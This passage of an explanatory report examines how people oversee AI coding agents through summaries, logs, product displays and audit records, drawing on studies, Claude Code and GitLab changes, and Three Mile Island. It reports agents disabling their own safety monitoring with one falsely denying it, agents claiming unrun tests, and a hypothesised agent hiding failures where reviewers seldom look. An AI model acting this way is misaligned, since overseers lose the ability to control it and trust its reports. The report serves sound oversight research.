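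The step numbers let a person check the model's answer against the original log. That check is essential, because the model named the wrong step in more than three-quarters of the long runs. In these tests, the model answered in one attempt from the condensed record, without going back to the log. It could choose only from the selected steps, so it could not be right when the rules had left out the decisive one. Step numbers also can't direct a person to something the agent didn't do, such as a test it never ran.

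As in the *DiLLS* experiment, Luo and colleagues used only failed runs, so they didn't test whether the method can tell failed runs from successful ones. They also didn't test whether correcting the step that the model identifies would repair the run.

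## Interviews, product defaults and incidents

Participants in the experiments checked a run because a researcher had asked them to, but people who use agents at work decide for themselves how much to check. In July and August 2025, three researchers at Microsoft asked 17 software developers how they did this (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most had at least seven years of programming experience, 16 used agents for work several times a week, and 12 also worked at Microsoft.

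### What developers check at work

The developers did much of their oversight before the run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. During the run, most never looked at the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to watch because the agent finished small tasks quickly. The users interviewed for Sidecar watched their agents far more.

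How closely developers reviewed the finished code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was slow even for small changes. One developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent a long time working out code they hadn't written. When an agent fixed a bug, it might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to reread everything.

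They coped by taking shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four. The right-hand column below applies them to the library upgrade.

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the library upgrade |
|---|---|
| Treat the agreed plan as a record of what the agent did | The plan includes testing, but the agent never ran the tests |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A false "all tests pass" reads the same as a true one |
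| Skim the output, the reasoning and the summary | A changed setting looks like a normal part of an installation |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar field | A developer new to the library can't tell what the setting should be |

The first shortcut is risky because agents often leave planned steps undone, as the SWE-chat sessions showed. The second is sounder if the developer sees the test results and the tests are good. One participant argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That position is coherent, but people would then have to review the tests instead, and the silent defects in the programming experiment had all passed automatic checks.

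Another participant gave two different agents the same prompt and had more confidence when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents make unrelated mistakes, because two agents that are each wrong one time in ten would both be wrong only one time in a hundred. But where the prompt leaves something out, both agents may make the same wrong assumption.

The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky or a reasonable way of coping, but they concluded that developers couldn't do a good enough review without them. Nobody counted the faults that got through, so the interviews don't show how good the reviews were. The interviews are also more than a year old and concern small tasks, so their findings may not apply well to today's longer runs.

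Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines do one task with Cline, a coding agent, and then surveyed them about it. The agent had to write a script that found a spreadsheet with a "dashboard" sheet and copied data from it into a new workbook. The engineers' experience ranged from under a year to more than ten years.

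All four participants concentrated while the agent was planning, and three of them read its plan and the conversation carefully. Once the agent started writing and running code, two looked away from the screen until it produced a result or a question. A third said, "I'm not reading all of that," a remark that gave the paper its title. At the end, they mostly checked the spreadsheet, not the script. Visible faults did bring one engineer's attention back. After noticing inconsistencies in the spreadsheet, the engineer gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was right.

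The engineers answered the survey without looking at the code. None knew how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. Catalan and colleagues interpret this as shallow engagement. It may also have been a sensible use of effort, since anyone can check a copied spreadsheet by opening it, and a careful reviewer doesn't need to count functions. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that what looks like shallow engagement can be an efficiently specified task, and that a long exchange with an agent can consist of automatic requests for corrections. The study covered only four people and one task, so it shows that attention can fall during a run, but not how often it does or what the consequences are.

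### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue that overseeing agents also wears down the abilities it requires over time.

They argue that an agent produces actions and text faster than anyone can follow and keeps asking for approval, so users begin to approve requests without close attention. Because the agent does the task, users also have fewer chances to look for evidence, question claims or learn how the work fits together. Their skills decline, and so does their *situation awareness*, or grasp of what is going on. This leaves them badly prepared for rare failures, when human judgement matters most.

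The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the original version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. But operators who no longer ran the plant by hand lost the skill they would need in an emergency. They also couldn't monitor well, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

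Mitchell and her co-authors describe a feedback loop that industrial plants didn't have. Companies often train and assess AI systems using people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified, easily skimmed plans. Users might then come to prefer a summarised view even as it gave them less information. An agent that learned which parts of its work overseers rarely inspect could also keep its failures to those parts. Mitchell and her co-authors present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a product.

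The evidence for the decline in skill is suggestive but indirect, because much of it comes from users' own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The position paper also cites the interview study that Passi co-wrote with Dhanorkar, and Passi worked on both, so the two are not independent. A more direct test would follow the same reviewers for several months and measure how many faults they caught.

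The position paper also responds to the objection that the problem will solve itself because users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This argument is only partly convincing, because the developers in the interviews had already adapted by planning more and delegating smaller tasks. It is unclear whether developers will keep these habits when agents can handle larger tasks.

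Another objection is that better displays and fuller logs will be enough. The paper supports better tools, but notes that a person has to think critically to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. People using the linked checklist became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which gives this some support. No display can make up for an exhausting shift or an employer that rewards the number of approvals, so the paper also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

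Their most useful proposal for judging a summarised view is to plant known errors in agents' output and see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer rejects fewer runs in autumn than in spring, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have become careless, and you can't tell which from the approval records. If the reviewer also caught 15 of 20 planted errors in spring but only 8 of 20 in autumn, carelessness becomes much more likely. The planted errors would have to be about equally hard to spot in both seasons and similar to those that agents really make. A company could run the same test with two displays to get the comparison that small laboratory studies have struggled to provide.

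Employers could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. The authors warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to assess staff, and that a measure loses value once people start working to satisfy it. To check the agents, the authors propose regular audits that compare summaries with raw action logs.

### Supervising many agents at once

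The practical argument for summaries is that people who supervise several agents can't read everything. One interviewed developer said that watching and criticising every step "is not scalable if I have to move fast". If ten agents each complete a 60-action run every half hour, they take 1,200 actions an hour, which leaves the supervisor three seconds for each.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes effective human oversight as difficult where agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when agents and sub-agents interact. It adds that the burden of overseeing an agent can undermine the reason for having one, which is that it works by itself.

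Bainbridge's paper also supports this side. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable, and a good summary would provide information for that judgement.

Full detail doesn't guarantee close reading either, and without a summary many reviewers would just skim the log. The agent's text put some of the engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study off reading it. Catalan and colleagues recommend flowcharts, graphs and speech to hold people's attention, along with designs that make users think before they accept a result.

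This is a strong argument against showing everyone everything, but a weaker one for any particular summary, since a supervisor with three seconds per action may also have too little time to open the stages that need checking. A company also chooses how many agents one person supervises, and it could reduce the workload by assigning fewer or sharing them among several people.

Summaries are also a poor fit for irreversible actions. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take them. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a supervisor who reads about it in an accurate summary learns too late to prevent it. Supervisors need the details before such actions, no matter how many other agents are waiting.

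### What products hide by default

Product teams make many of the choices about what users see. In early 2026, Claude Code users objected when its default display stopped naming the files the agent read. The software grouped file reads and searches under a summary line, and users had to switch to another view to see the names.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, wrote that the team had changed "verbose" mode to show full file paths again and moved further detail behind a keyboard shortcut. File names were therefore still available, but one user in the same discussion wrote that he had often used them to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another found verbose mode far too detailed and had trouble keeping their place when switching to it, much like the readers of folded diagrams who had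 to move between views.

Anthropic partly changed course, according to its changelog. From 17 February 2026, the display showed the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working through a group. This helps a user who is watching more than one who returns ten minutes later, though the latter may need the names more.

A file path takes up only one line and can show at a glance that an agent is in the wrong folder. In the earlier calculation, including it raises both the chance that the user notices a problem from the summary and the chance that they look further. But when a run reads hundreds of files, the list itself becomes something to skim, so the complaint that the display should be configurable is reasonable. The default still matters, though. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees, an experienced developer, used an agent in its default mode and had "not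 messed around with the configurations too much".

The team also hid the model's reasoning in Claude Code by default. According to Cherny, they did this "since most people don't look at it", and the change affected the interface but not the reasoning itself. It also made the product respond faster, because it no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning, though users could turn them back on. Speed is a real benefit, but the number of people who look at the reasoning is a less reliable guide to its value, since a reviewer may need it in only one run out of fifty. A better measure would be how often those who looked caught something they would otherwise have missed.

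Hiding warnings involves the same trade-off. In January 2026, Anthropic changed the explanations shown with Claude Code's permission requests so that they no longer rated routine work, such as installing packages or running tests, as medium risk. Fewer needless warnings should make the remaining ones easier to notice. But in the library upgrade, the agent changed the setting during a routine installation, which is the kind of work no longer rated as medium risk.

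Even a simple count can mislead. The changelog for 18 February lists fixes for an indicator that overstated how many tools an agent had used, and for line counts that always showed 1 on Windows. Ordinary software produced those numbers, not a model describing its work, so a reviewer could have seen "1" beside a large edit even if the agent had reported its work accurately.

GitLab, a platform where teams store code and review changes, observes that an agent may change a project in several ways without a person reviewing each step. It says engineering leaders now ask, "how can we prove what it did?" GitLab sells tools for providing that proof, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its notes for version 19.3 list a view that shows an agent's task plan beside the details of its session, for two subscription tiers. The plan helps a reviewer follow the session, but it shows what the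 agent intended to do, which may differ from what it did.

GitLab 19.5, released in October 2026, put agents and their governance at the centre of the platform, according to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GitLab 19.6* that the next version, released on 19 November, logs every action an agent takes through GitLab's MCP server, which lets outside agents work with the platform. Each entry shows who did what, when and to which resource, and is marked as an MCP action, so an auditor can tell what a person did directly from what an agent did in that person's name. Teams previously had to rely on logs kept by each agent's own software.

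A central record is harder to overlook than logs scattered across many computers, and the agent doesn't write it. But it covers only what passes through that connection. If the developer's agent did the library upgrade on her own computer and then opened a merge request through GitLab, the audit log would include the merge request but not show that the agent had skipped the tests. The entries are also on a separate governance page, so a developer who reviews only the code change may never see them.

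### Three Mile Island: a command shown as a result

The best-known case of a misleading status display is much older than AI agents. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened normally to release pressure, then failed to close. The valve's indicator light in the control room went out, and the operators believed the valve had shut. But the light showed only the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before the operators closed a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

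The display showed the command accurately but did not show its result. The truthful status condition guards against the same omission in a summarised view.

More detail in general would probably not have helped the operators, who already had a lot of it. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve pointed to a leak, but they discounted it because they were used to high readings there from an earlier, smaller leak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A complete log of an agent's run can similarly hide the decisive entry among less important ones.

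A direct reading of the valve's position would have been more useful. After the accident, US regulators required plants to install an indicator that provides one. This reading would have removed a false reason for believing that the valve was closed, though it might not have been enough by itself, since the operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The equivalent for a coding agent is to show the result of the latest test run instead of a tick, or to say plainly that no test run exists.

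### OpenAI: a false denial about monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent pushed too hard to finish its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

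In the case with the denial, the agent's account was false about the point a safety reviewer would most want to know. A reviewer who relied on it would have believed that the monitoring was intact. The light at Three Mile Island, by contrast, showed a true fact that people misunderstood. Opening more of the agent's own text might have produced another false statement or an admission in its reasoning, but an independent record of changes to the monitoring would have been better than either.

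Fuller detail would have helped here only if the record was outside the agent's control and a person or some software treated a change to the monitoring as important. An agent that can weaken monitoring may also be able to reduce what gets recorded. If the agent thought it was following a routine instruction, the change could sit among many ordinary steps, as the changed setting did in the library upgrade. An alert that fires whenever monitoring changes would be more dependable than relying on a reviewer to notice the change.

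Safety staff may still not know the cause of an incident when a record establishes what happened. OpenAI could say that the denial was false but couldn't satisfactorily explain the agents' behaviour.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Both cases show that a person can rely on a status or a report that doesn't match the facts. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody writes an investigation when the indicator light was right or when a supervisor read a one-line summary and correctly accepted the work.

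They also don't show that full logs would do better. Suppose that reviewers with summaries miss 20 faulty runs and reviewers with full logs miss 30 in the same number of runs. A collection of failures involving summaries would contain up to 20 alarming cases in which the summary left out a fact that was in the log. People would blame the other 30 misses on ordinary carelessness rather than on the display. Only a comparison that counts both groups' misses and false alarms could show that the summaries worked better.

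Hindsight makes the missing detail look more obvious than it was. After the accident, everyone knew that the valve's position mattered, but the control room's designers had to choose beforehand among thousands of possible readings. Designers of summarised views face the same problem with settings, files and commands. Naming the setting that a view should have shown is easy afterwards, but writing a rule that picks it out without also picking out hundreds of harmless ones is much harder.

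The known cases also leave out failures that nobody discovered. OpenAI could describe a false denial only because someone found out it was false. If a summary hides a fault well enough, nobody will report it, so published cases probably over-represent faults that people found another way. The cases are still useful for designing tests. A company could give reviewers a mix of sound runs and runs with a false "completed" status or an unreported change to monitoring, then count how many of each they reject.
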